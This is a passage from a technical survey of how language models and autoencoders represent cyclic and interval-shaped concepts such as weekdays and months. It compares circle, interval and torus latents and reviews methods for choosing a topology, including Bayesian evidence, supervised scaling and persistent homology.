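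With only a few values, the reconstruction may show no visible error. Batson and colleagues found a badly reconstructed point only when the training set had 15 or more equally spaced points, because with fewer points the break fit in a gap between them. That threshold is specific to their networks and training settings. Still, seven days and twelve months are below it, so an interval latent could plausibly reconstruct either set well while placing its first and last values at opposite ends.

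### A circle latent on an interval or a torus

A circle latent fitted to an interval may leave part of the circle unused. If the values lie on a straight segment in activation space, the encoder's two weighted sums u and v also trace a straight segment. The angles along that segment span at most 180 degrees, so at least half of the circle has no data. The decoder curve must still close, so it returns from the last value to the first through vectors that match no input.

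A curved interval can fill more of the circle, which makes circular distances misleading. Suppose ages from 0 to 100 occupy 300 degrees. Ages 0 and 50 are 150 degrees apart, but ages 0 and 100 are only 60 degrees apart across the unused arc. If the data fill the whole circle, the two ends meet, and a smooth decoder has to blur them together or change very quickly between them. A plot of the occupied positions would show an unused arc, but a gap alone does not prove that the data form an interval, since weekdays form a cycle and also leave gaps.

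On a torus, a circle latent can encode only one of the two angles. For example, the points (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β) form a torus, and each has squared length 2. If the latent's position follows α, it reconstructs the first two coordinates and leaves a squared error of 1. A second circle latent can recover β here because each point is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, which isn't true of a doughnut's surface.

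A flexible decoder can keep the reconstruction error low by tracing a curve that winds around the torus. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 10t, sin 10t) passes close to every point on the torus and leaves a mean squared error of only about 0.03. The position t then gives α roughly, while small changes in t set β, so an error of 2 degrees in t changes β by 20 degrees. Two weighted sums cannot compute such a position, so the encoder must be more complex too.

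*Diffusion Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes a related mismatch, between toroidal data and a spherical latent space. The data were copies of a simple wave pattern shifted by different amounts in two directions, so they formed a torus. A model with a spherical latent space left large parts of the sphere empty. Among the closed shapes, a torus gave by far the lowest reconstruction error. Ordinary three-dimensional space gave an even lower error, although the total losses are hard to compare because they include different penalties.

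### Why an angle must jump somewhere

Even when the data form a circle, no encoder can give every activation vector an angle that is correct on the circle and never jumps. Suppose one could, and take a disc whose rim is the circle. Going round the rim once gives a winding number (the net number of turns) of 1, and this number cannot change as the loop shrinks continuously to a tiny loop round the centre. But the points on the tiny loop are so close together that their angles must be almost the same, which makes its winding number 0. The angle must therefore jump somewhere inside the disc.

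*Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (de Haan and Falorsi, 2018) proves a more general result that also covers spheres and tori. A continuous encoder can recover positions on the shape, but extending it to the whole surrounding space always introduces a discontinuity. Dividing (u, v) by its length confines the discontinuity to inputs where u and v are both zero.

This placement is convenient if the length of (u, v) also serves as the strength. The inputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) get opposite positions, but on a unit circle their contributions differ by only 0.02. At the centre, the strength is zero, so the missing position has no effect. A separate gate removes this protection. If it gives both inputs a strength of 1, their contributions differ by 2.

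Noise makes positions unreliable even at some distance from the centre. Suppose u and v each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reported position is more than 90 degrees wrong whenever the noise reverses the component along the true direction. This happens to 16% of inputs with a true length of 0.1, 2.3% at 0.2, and 0.1% at 0.3. In a sparse dictionary, many inputs will fall near the centre, because each latent's concept is absent most of the time. A threshold on strength can remove most of the meaningless positions, but it also removes some faint, real ones.

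In *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders*, Davidson, Falorsi and colleagues (2018) saw a similar instability in a network that predicts links between documents by comparing learned vectors. Near the origin, noise can greatly change the angle between two vectors, and training pushed the vectors outwards. Restricting them to a sphere raised a standard accuracy score from 92.7 to 94.1 on one citation network and from 90.3 to 94.7 on another, but lowered it from 97.1 to 96.0 on a third, larger network.

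A circle latent cannot handle the bottom of the bowl of colours by setting its strength to zero, because a colour is still present there. It has to report some hue, even though hue has no definite value at that point.

### Autoencoders with a prescribed topology

Research on variational autoencoders (VAEs) gives the most direct evidence of what happens when the latent space and the data have different topologies. A standard VAE has a penalty that pushes its latent codes towards a bell-curve distribution. If the data form a ring, this penalty pulls the codes into the middle, where the ring has no points. Davidson and colleagues tested this by placing three clusters of points on a circle and mapping them into 100 dimensions with a noisy, nonlinear transformation. The standard VAE's codes collapsed towards the centre, while a VAE with a circular latent space recovered the ring almost perfectly.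 An ordinary autoencoder, without the penalty, also recovered most of it.

Davidson and colleagues also tried spherical latents on images of handwritten digits, which have no obvious spherical structure. Spheres fitted the images better than flat spaces in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, about as well in 20, and worse in 40. They attribute the gains to spherical latents not being pulled towards the centre. A better fit with a spherical latent is therefore weak evidence that the data lie on a sphere.

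Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018), in *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*, generated 64-dimensional vectors from known three-dimensional rotations, trained plain autoencoders on them, and followed 1,000 paths of gradually changing inputs to look for jumps in the code. With three ordinary latent numbers, every path had a jump. Of four versions that used rotations as their latent space, only one had no jumps. Its encoder outputs two three-dimensional vectors and makes them perpendicular to define a rotation. The other three encoders pass through spaces that cannot hold a continuous copy of all rotations, and at least 99% of their paths had jumps.

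Their second experiment used a million images of a coloured cube and scored models by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Flat latents scored 140.7 with three dimensions, 64.0 with ten and 55.7 with 30. The rotation latent scored 46.9 with a decoder that rotates learned features, but 123.6 with an ordinary decoder. The rotation models also had two extra training terms, one of which requires pairs of images with nearly the same rotation. In a separate comparison, removing both terms worsened the best model's score from 45.2 to 235.2. The correct topology worked well only with the right encoder, a suitable decoder and extra information. Falorsi and colleagues also note that their method requires knowing the topology beforehand.

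*Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (Van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any product of circles, intervals and lines, and to shapes made by gluing together matching points of such a product. The Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, is one of these shapes. Each circle or interval has its own penalty, and the penalties are summed, so a designer can build a latent space one coordinate at a time.

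They tested the method on 2,000 points from each of three known shapes, mapped into 50 dimensions, and on rotated or shifted handwritten digits. The table gives the geodesic stress, which measures how much distances along the learned shape differ from the true ones after rescaling. Zero is a perfect match. Anchors are training examples whose positions the researchers assigned.

| Data | Flat latents | Matching topology | Matching topology with anchors |
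|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 0.296 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Torus | 0.394 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Möbius strip | 0.327 | 0.294 | 0.067 |
| Rotated digits | 0.625 | 0.501 | 0.325 |
| Shifted digits | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.164 |

Matching the topology always reduced the stress, but on three of the five datasets most of the improvement came from the anchors. Without them, the model of the Möbius strip often set the height of every point to about the middle of the strip. Its test error was 0.209, compared with 0.122 for flat latents, and anchors reduced it to 0.128. Anchors are a form of labelling, so they are not available to a dictionary trained on unlabelled activations.

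Reconstruction error was a poor guide to the topology. On the cylinder, the test error was 0.150 for flat latents and 0.148 for the matching topology, but the stress differed by more than a factor of three. Choosing a topology therefore requires measures of shape as well.

Van Hulst and colleagues also varied the penalty weight, training 50 models of each kind at each value. On the torus, the matching topology reconstructed the data better at almost every weight. On the cylinder and the Möbius strip, flat latents did as well or slightly better when the penalty was very weak. A coordinate dictionary has no penalty on position, so the benefit of a matching topology may be smaller there than in a typical VAE.

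Without anchors or a strong penalty, an encoder often fails to learn even a circle. Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues trained models with a circular latent space on images of a rotating object in *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023). They ran each model 15 times from different random starting weights and counted how often the encoder learned a continuous, one-to-one map from rotations to positions.

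| Model | L-shaped block | Teapot | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, standard penalty | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VAE, penalty four times as strong | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| VAE with several possible positions, same strong penalty | 9 | 13 | 7 |

The plain autoencoder is the closest to a coordinate latent, because it has no penalty on position, and it succeeded in only 2 of 45 runs. Most failures came from a figure of eight in the encoder's two outputs:

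(u, v) = (cos θ sin θ, sin θ)

As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the position moves from 45 to 135. At θ = 180, (u, v) passes through the origin and the position jumps to 315. As θ goes from 180 to 360, the position moves backwards to 225, then jumps back to 45. Half of the circle is unused, and the position moves in the wrong direction for half of the data. Almost every input still has its own position, so the decoder can reconstruct nearly everything.

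Small training steps cannot easily repair this. Reversing one half would mean moving it through the other, which would temporarily give different inputs the same position and raise the loss. If the coordinate latent has a separate gate, the outputs u and v also tend to grow during training, which makes it harder for the curve to cross the origin. They grow because the loss depends only on the direction of (u, v), so each gradient step is at a right angle to (u, v) and, in the simplest case, lengthens it slightly. If the length of (u, v) is the strength, the sparsity penalty and the reconstruction error limit its growth.

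The last model in the table avoids some of these traps by letting the encoder output a probability distribution with several peaks. The model takes the highest peak as the position, so a small change in the weights can move the position to a distant part of the circle without passing through the points in between. A torus, needed for images of the L-shaped block that varied in both angle and colour, was harder to learn. The VAE learned the correct map in 1 of 15 runs, and the model with several peaks in 7. Esmaeili and colleagues used a single object present in every image, whereas a dictionary has to learn many such maps at once from inputs in which most concepts are absent.

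## How the topology is chosen

The simplest way to choose a topology is to reason from what the concept means. The week repeats, which suggests a circle, and age has two extremes, which suggests an interval. This method needs no data, but the concept must already be known. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for studying brain circuits, partly relies on this method. The toolkit computes one angle for cells that track the direction of an animal's head, and two for grid cells, which track location with a pattern that repeats in two directions.

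A concept's meaning can suggest the wrong topology, because a network may not arrange the concept as people do, or may arrange it in more than one way. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave language models sentences containing calendar dates. At the end of the prompt, the models' representations of the dates formed a circle when the question was who did something first, but separate clusters when it was who was born in a given season. The dates were the same in both cases, so their meaning alone could not have determined the topology.

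### Comparing held-out error

Another option is to train one latent of each type and compare their reconstruction errors on new activation vectors. For a fair comparison, each type should have the same number of decoder vectors. With five vectors, a circle latent can have an offset and two harmonics, a torus latent can have an offset and one harmonic for each angle, and an interval latent can have a cubic spline with two pieces.

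A torus latent has an advantage over a circle latent even when both have the same number of parameters, because it outputs an extra number for every input. The encoder computes the position from the same vector that the decoder must reconstruct, so the extra angle can fit noise even in held-out data. Suppose the data lie on a circle in a five-dimensional space, with a little noise of variance σ² in every dimension. With an ideal encoder, the strength and angle of a circle latent fit the noise in two dimensions and leave an error of 3σ². A torus latent whose surface contains the same circle fits the noise in three dimensions and leaves 2σ². Its held-out error is a third lower, even though the data have no second angle.

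A failed training run can also make the right topology look wrong. The plain autoencoders described earlier learned a correct circular map in only 2 of 45 runs, so each candidate topology needs several random starts. Reconstruction error doesn't always distinguish the topologies, either. On the cylinder data of van Hulst and colleagues, flat latents and latents with the matching topology had almost the same error.

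### A precedent in neuroscience

Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, compared topologies in a way that avoids rewarding an extra angle for fitting noise. They modelled the activity of neuron i in condition j, such as a moment in time, as

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ(gⱼ) + noise

Here gⱼ is a position on a chosen shape, and the tuning curve fᵢ gives neuron i's average response at each position. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, makes smooth tuning curves more probable without fixing their form. Together, the neurons' tuning curves map each position to a vector of activities, so they act as a decoder curve without a separate strength.

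To score a shape, Jensen and colleagues fitted the model's smoothness and noise settings on half of the conditions. For the other conditions, they inferred each position from half of the neurons and predicted the activity of the rest. An angle that fits noise in the first half of the neurons does not help predict independent noise in the others.

On ten datasets simulated from a torus, a torus model predicted better than a flat-plane model. A second test used ten simulated datasets each from a torus, the set of three-dimensional rotations and a sphere in four-dimensional space. The model with the true shape had the highest held-out likelihood on all 30 datasets.

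They also tested the method on recordings from head-direction circuits. In fruit flies, a circle gave lower prediction error and higher likelihood than a line. The line model was most uncertain near its two ends, where it had fewer nearby data points because it could not wrap around. In a mouse, the circle's held-out log likelihood was higher by an average of 127 across ten splits of the data.

Fitting can also remove an unneeded angle. Jensen and colleagues fitted a torus to data from a ring and let the model learn how quickly the responses change along each angle. In the fitted model, the responses did not depend on one of the angles, which left a circle. The torus model then had the same score as a circle model, so the score gave no reason to prefer the simpler shape.

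The model assumes that a single position explains all the neurons. But an activation vector in a language model contains several concepts, and these can disturb both halves of its entries in the same way. An extra angle could then predict a second concept but appear to be part of the first.

### Bayesian evidence

Bayesian evidence is the probability of the data under a given shape, averaged over all the curves the shape allows, with more weight on curves that seemed more plausible beforehand. A flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it scores lower than a simple shape that fits equally well. Researchers usually compare natural logarithms of the evidence, measured in nats. A difference of 5 nats means the data are about 150 times as probable under one shape as under the other.

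The penalty for flexibility is easy to calculate for a single extra term. Suppose we add wφ to the prediction of one coordinate, where φ is a known function of the concept's value and w is an unknown weight. Let α be the prior variance of w, σ² the noise variance, S the sum of φ² over the examples, and ŵ the best-fitting weight. If φ is unrelated to the terms already in the model, the log evidence changes by about

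ŵ²S/(2σ²) − ½ ln(1 + αS/σ²)

The first part rewards the better fit and the second penalises the extra flexibility. For 8,000 examples and a cosine term, S is about 4,000. If α and σ² are both 1, the penalty is 4.1 nats, and the better fit outweighs it for any weight above 0.046. With this much data, the evidence favours an extra term even when its effect is only 5% of the noise level.

The method takes a labelled value for every example, a list of candidate shapes, a noise model and a prior. It scores each candidate, but the highest-scoring one may still be a poor description if the list omits the true shape. A wrong noise model can also exaggerate the differences between scores, because small errors add up over thousands of examples.

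### Shapes of arithmetic concepts

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to labelled arithmetic concepts in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The models added or multiplied two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers read the activations at the final equals sign in five layers of each model, and used only problems the model answered correctly.

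They defined 108 concepts, including the two input numbers, the carries and the digits of the answer. They analysed three versions of the activations: one unchanged, one with the direction that promotes the answer token removed, and one with every vector rescaled to length one. Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and version is one case, for a total of 4,860.

In each case, they first found the directions, typically about nine, along which the centroids varied more than chance would predict. They then compared seven curves in the space of those directions. In the table, v is the concept's value, s is v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω = 2π/T for a period T estimated from the centroids. Each curve is a weighted sum of its listed terms and a constant.

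| Candidate | Terms | Cases with the highest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 13 |
| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 4 |
| Open helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s | 2 |
| Torus | cos ω₁v, sin ω₁v, cos ω₂v, sin ω₂v | 230 |
| Concentric | A circle with a fixed, gradual change in radius | 0 |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s cos ωv, s sin ωv | 1,208 |

The counts add up to the 1,457 cases in which all seven candidates could be compared. In 338 of these, the winner also passed stricter tests. It led the runner-up by at least 5 nats, or 10 if the concept had six or fewer values, and stayed ahead under nine combinations of random seed and prior variance. Its held-out error was at most 10% above that of the best alternative. All 338 winners were ribbons or tori. The 338 results are not independent, because the same concept recurs at several layers and under all three treatments.

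Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belonged to the labelled concept. They removed the directions of related concepts, such as the two digits that produce a carry, and fitted the shape again. In 253 of 1,330 cases, the shape was better supported than the cubic baseline, so they attributed it to the labelled concept. The other 1,077 shapes may come from the related concepts.

Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points when the part of the activation along all the concept's directions was replaced with its average, and by 7.7 points when this was done only for the directions that the fitted shape used. Only 46 cases passed every test of decoding, shape, ownership and effect on the answer.

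### Why the ribbon usually wins

A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. It becomes an open helix if the weights on s cos ωv and s sin ωv are zero, and a circle if the weight on s is also zero. The best-fitting ribbon therefore fits at least as well as the best circle or open helix, and either of these can be chosen only if the ribbon's extra terms improve the fit too little to offset their penalty.

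With thousands of examples, even a very small improvement in fit can outweigh the penalty for extra terms. That penalty is only a few nats per term in each coordinate, while the winner led the cubic baseline by a median of 10,866 nats in strongly supported comparisons for the main concepts. A win for the ribbon therefore shows that some trend or change in radius improves on a perfect circle, but not that the departure from a circle is large or that a more irregular closed curve would fit worse.

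The circle in the table has only one harmonic, so it is always flat. The only closed candidate with more harmonics is the torus, which is a curve despite its name, because a single value v sets both of its angles. Its two periods come from T, 2T, 3T and T/2. If they are 10 and 5, the curve closes after ten values and has the same form as a Fourier decoder with two harmonics. A circle latent could represent that curve, so selecting the torus is not evidence of two independent angles. With longer periods, the data may cover only part of the closed curve.

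Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the ribbon's success. Numbers up to 99 keep increasing while their last digits repeat, so describing them takes both a trend and a cycle. Near the end of the network, the activations also begin to turn towards the answer token, and the ribbon's extra terms could describe that turn. But the ribbon had the highest evidence in 83% of the cases tested for ownership, whether or not the answer token's direction was removed.

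A more direct test for choosing a latent would compare closed and open curves with the same number of terms. The closest comparison is between the torus, which has four terms, and the ribbon, which has five, although the torus has two periods and the ribbon has one period and a trend.

### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Supervised multidimensional scaling compares shapes through the distances between their points. A researcher first chooses the ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between every two labelled values. For dates on a unit circle, with the year rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this distance is

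d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The method then learns a linear map W from activation vectors to a few dimensions, so that the distances between the mapped points match the ideal distances as closely as possible. On held-out examples, it measures the remaining mismatch as stress:

S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven distance functions. Four describe intervals (a line, a semicircle and logarithmic versions of both), two describe circles, and one describes separate clusters. They tested five instruction-tuned models and three base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

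One of the two circles fitted calendar dates best in all eight models and times of day best in seven. A logarithmic line fitted durations best in every model, and a semicircle fitted twentieth-century dates best in six. These shapes all describe labelled concepts rather than latents from a trained dictionary.

A linear map can make unrelated data look organised, so Tiblias and colleagues ran a control with shuffled labels. For durations in one Llama model, the score −log S was 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with shuffled ones, where higher is better. This indicates that the method found real structure, but the control does not show which shape is correct. Competing shapes often scored so closely that the team had to resample the data 500 times to establish which one clearly fit best. The models may also hold several valid arrangements at once.

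A linear map fitted to only seven values, such as the days of the week, can match a circle, a line or a shuffled circle perfectly. The seven centroids generally span six dimensions, so a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane. Testing the map on held-out sentences about the same days does not solve this, because their activations lie near the same centroids. Calendar dates allow a stronger test, because a researcher can leave out some dates when fitting the map and then check where it places them.

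The number of output dimensions also affects the comparison. Tiblias and colleagues used three dimensions, where at most four points can all be the same distance from each other. Seven equally distant clusters need six dimensions, so a three-dimensional comparison would be biased against treating the weekdays as separate states.

### Persistent homology and circular coordinates

Persistent homology detects holes in a cloud of points and needs no labels or candidate curves. It joins every pair of points closer than a distance r and fills in each triangle whose three sides are present. As r grows, loops appear and are later filled by triangles. A loop that lasts over a wide range of r probably reflects the shape of the data, while short-lived loops are usually noise.

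In persistent homology, a circle has one lasting loop, while a torus has two and a cavity. An interval has no lasting loops, but neither does a filled disc or a single blob, so the absence of loops alone does not support an interval latent. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) uses this method to distinguish discs, circles and tori in small networks trained on modular addition, with point clouds of 3,481 points each.

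*Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (2009) describes an algorithm that uses a lasting loop to give each point a position. The algorithm assigns a whole number to every joined pair of points so that the numbers add up to one around the loop and to zero around every filled triangle. It then uses least squares to spread this total turn as evenly as possible over the pairs. Adding up the resulting fractions along a path from a starting point gives the position as a fraction of a full turn. Each lasting loop produces one angle, so a researcher does not have to fix the number of angles in advance.

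According to *Subsampling, aligning, and averaging to find circular coordinates in recurrent time series* (2024), an output with only short-lived loops may mean that the loops are too small to reflect the data's shape, or that a circle is the wrong description. Several lasting loops may mean that the data have several independent angles.

*Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) matches known variables to loops by ranking candidate angles by how well they follow each loop, and reports loops that no candidate explains. The method needs a clear loop, and the computation it requires limits the number of points. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (2025) describes a common compromise for large recordings, which is to compute two angles for 1,200 selected moments and interpolate the rest.

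### What seven centroids can show

Seven centroids are too few to determine the topology. If the days are evenly spaced on a unit circle, a loop appears at r = 0.87 and closes at r = 1.95. If they lie on an open arc instead, with 50 degrees between neighbours and a gap of 60 degrees between the two ends, the loop appears at 1.00 and closes at 1.93. The two results are indistinguishable in practice, especially since the real weekdays are not evenly spaced either. Seven separate states with the same centroids would give the same result.

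The order of the centroids for the seven days of the week adds some information. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest round trip through them follows the calendar, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because there are 360 possible round trips. But the days would also have this order if they lay on an open arc with a short gap, or if they were seven separate states around a ring.

Telling a circle from an open arc requires data near the possible ends. Sentences about the night between Sunday and Monday could show whether activations cross that gap as they cross the gaps between other consecutive days. Finer divisions also help. Evenly spaced on a circle, 365 dates would be about one degree apart, so even a ten-degree gap between 31 December and 1 January would stand out.

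Distinguishing a continuous curve from separate points requires inputs with intermediate values. Besides the clock times and web text described earlier, Gupta and colleagues tried sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant, but these did not fill the gaps either. The test must use individual activations, because averaging Monday and Tuesday activations creates an intermediate point where no input's activation lies.

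Differences in context can also make the gaps between days look filled. In the web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the original scatter came from contexts that shifted all seven days together.

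### A planted ring of eight states

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested for a ring whose true order was known. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions from an SAE. At each token, the program kept the same direction with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A smaller model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict the text.

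The centroids of the eight states in the smaller model seemed to form a ring in the right order. But activations just after a change of state could still carry information about the previous state, which was always a neighbour. Including them in the averages would pull neighbouring centroids together, and this alone could create a ring. Jerpelea therefore recomputed the centroids using only tokens before the first change in each document, and the ring disappeared from the two directions of greatest variation.

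A more specific test still found it. Jerpelea fitted the eight centroids μᵢ, measured from their average, with one harmonic in the planted order:

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

The planted ring order explained 38% of the variation among the centroids, more than any of the other 2,519 ring orders. It ranked near the middle for a model trained on text with no steering and for another trained on text that jumped between the eight states at random.

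The effect is real but modest. Eight centroids vary in at most seven dimensions and the fitted plane covers two, so the average share of variance explained over all orders is exactly 2/7, or about 29%. The planted order is only nine percentage points above that. A ring order is also not enough to justify a continuous position, since the program in this test had a ring order but never used a state between two neighbours. Jerpelea did not compare the ring with an open arc. A second corpus in which the states move along a line could show whether the test distinguishes them.

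### Choosing a topology during training

Choosing a topology is harder for a dictionary latent than for a labelled concept because nobody knows in advance which inputs contain the latent's concept or what value it takes in each one. Both the evidence comparison and supervised multidimensional scaling need those values. Using the dictionary's own estimated positions would bias the test towards the topology its encoder was built for, since an encoder built for a circle has already placed them on a circle.

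Other concepts also obscure the shape. In the synthetic benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, for example, a dictionary has to subtract three other shapes to isolate one, while it is still learning all of them. If a sentence gives both a weekday and a month, the activations can form a torus even though two separate circle latents would describe them. Persistent homology would correctly find two loops without showing whether they belong to one latent or two.

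The choices also depend on one another, because changing one latent's topology alters what is left for the others to explain. With three possible topologies for each of 1,000 latents, there are about 10⁴⁷⁷ combinations. Flat latents further complicate the choice because, in a mixed dictionary, they could tile parts of a ring before a circle latent learns it.

Gradient descent cannot turn a circle into an interval, but it can shrink the effect of an unneeded angle, as in the torus model of Jensen and colleagues. A dictionary could therefore start with torus latents and penalise the decoder vectors of the second angle. However, Jensen and colleagues tested a single latent shared by all the data, and a dictionary would have to shrink the effects of thousands of angles while its latents compete for inputs.

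Topology tests are less practical for rare concepts. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, collecting 3,000 examples for a single test takes about 30 million tokens. The test may then need to be repeated as the other latents change.

A simpler approach separates the two problems. A researcher can train a flat dictionary, group latents that seem to describe the same concept, and test the topology of the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. The chosen shapes can then be used to initialise the coordinate latents of a second dictionary. This avoids changing topologies during training, but any mistake in the grouping also affects the choice of shape.

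## Days of the week and months of the year

Researchers found the circles for weekdays and months by grouping the latents of flat dictionaries after training. Researchers have since disagreed about why language models have these circles and whether the points between neighbouring days mean anything. A circle latent describes weekdays well only if models use the order of the days or the positions between them.

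### Finding the rings

Engels and colleagues used existing SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 and trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. In the simpler version of their method, they linked every pair of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. A ring can form one cluster even though latents on opposite sides point in nearly opposite directions, because a chain of neighbours connects them. For seven evenly spaced weekday latents, any threshold below 0.62 links the whole ring.

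They then reconstructed each activation vector from one cluster's latents alone and plotted the result along its principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a ring. The first component usually tracked intensity, and the ring appeared in the second and third. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone than to a flat circle, as it would be for a circle latent with an offset outside its plane.

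Two scores based on the reducibility test help to automatically find clusters of latents that encode irreducible features, meaning features that don't split into simpler ones. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate of a two-dimensional view gives about the other, at the rotation where it gives the least. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined.

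A low mixture index does not rule out seven separate states. With noiseless points, if each day had its own axis perpendicular to the others, one thin band could contain six of the seven days, or 86% of the points. If the days were instead spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, no thin band could contain more than two of them, or 29%. The index therefore depends on whether the states share a plane, and it would be equally low for a ring with nothing between the days.

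### Adding days and months

Engels and colleagues next looked for tasks in which models use the rings. They asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday or which month is four months from January, varying the starting point and the interval. They counted a model as correct if the right answer had the highest score among the seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
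|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 correct answers for weekdays and 12 for months. GPT-2 has both rings but does no better than guessing, so a ring is not evidence that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the team edited the ring. They reduced the activation at the day or month token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the ideal point on a circle, (cos t, sin t). To turn Monday into Thursday, they set the map's output to Thursday's ideal point and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

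Edits in the plane from the flat SAE also worked, although no single latent in that SAE represented the ring. At layer 8 of Mistral, these edits put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.01 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for edits with the fitted circle. When the team reused both layer 8 maps at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle gave none.

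These edits used only seven target points, so they could also have worked if the model stored the days as seven separate states. In a further experiment at layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to many angles and distances from the centre. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which they take as evidence that the model encodes the day as an angle. But seven flat latents would divide the plane in the same way. If the latent with the largest reading determines the day, each day gets a wedge of the plane, and moving outwards within a wedge doesn't change the answer.

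### How word counts produce a ring

A ring can arise from the statistics of text before a model does any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive its shape from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ be the overall probability of word i. They define

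Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero if the two words occur independently and positive if they appear together more often than they would by chance. Simple models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from these counts alone. The principal components of these word vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of M, its strongest patterns of variation.

Suppose Mᵢⱼ for two months depends only on how many months apart they are. Each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. Apart from a common scale, the vector for month j is

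(√λ₁ cos t, √λ₁ sin t, √λ₂ cos 2t, √λ₂ sin 2t, …), with t = 2πj/12

Here λₖ measures how strongly the counts vary with harmonic k. This is a Fourier decoder curve at twelve positions, and the first harmonic alone gives the familiar circle.

The sizes of the harmonics depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as months get further apart. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits real text well. For many evenly spaced words, the variance in harmonic k is then proportional to

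1/(1 + (πσk)²)

where σ is the gap, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of about 2.7. The exact version for twelve months gives the first harmonic at most 63% of the variance, when the decline is very slow. In that case the second has 17% and the third 8%. A faster decline spreads the variance more evenly. These percentages are calculations from the model, not measurements, but they suggest that a circle latent with only one harmonic would miss at least 37% of the variation among the months. They also offer a reason why the rings look tidy in two dimensions and bend through a third.

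The theory is exact only for simple word vectors, but the shapes it predicts also match those of the months and years in text embedding models and large language models. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from the counts for English Wikipedia, and word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a ring in the right order. They excluded May from their plot of this result. Other words also indicate the season, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the number words from one to seventeen was not.

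In Karkada and colleagues' explanation, every seasonal word has its own time of year, which can fall anywhere on the circle. The circle of months may therefore have meaningful positions between the twelve month names. The theory gives no similar reason to expect meaningful positions between weekdays, and the cases they analyze are calendar months, historical years and places, not weekdays.

### Twelve correlated features

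The same statistics support a different reading, in which each month is a separate feature with its own fixed direction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on word lists from Wikipedia. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, and the network compressed it to 1,000 numbers and then reconstructed it. The network is a toy model of superposition, not a language model or a dictionary trained on one.

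Each month is either present or absent in the input, but the directions the network learned for the months form a ring in calendar order. January appears more often with December and February than with August, so the network saves capacity by giving neighbouring months similar directions. Overlap between related words can also help, as when December is present and its direction adds to the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct. If all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

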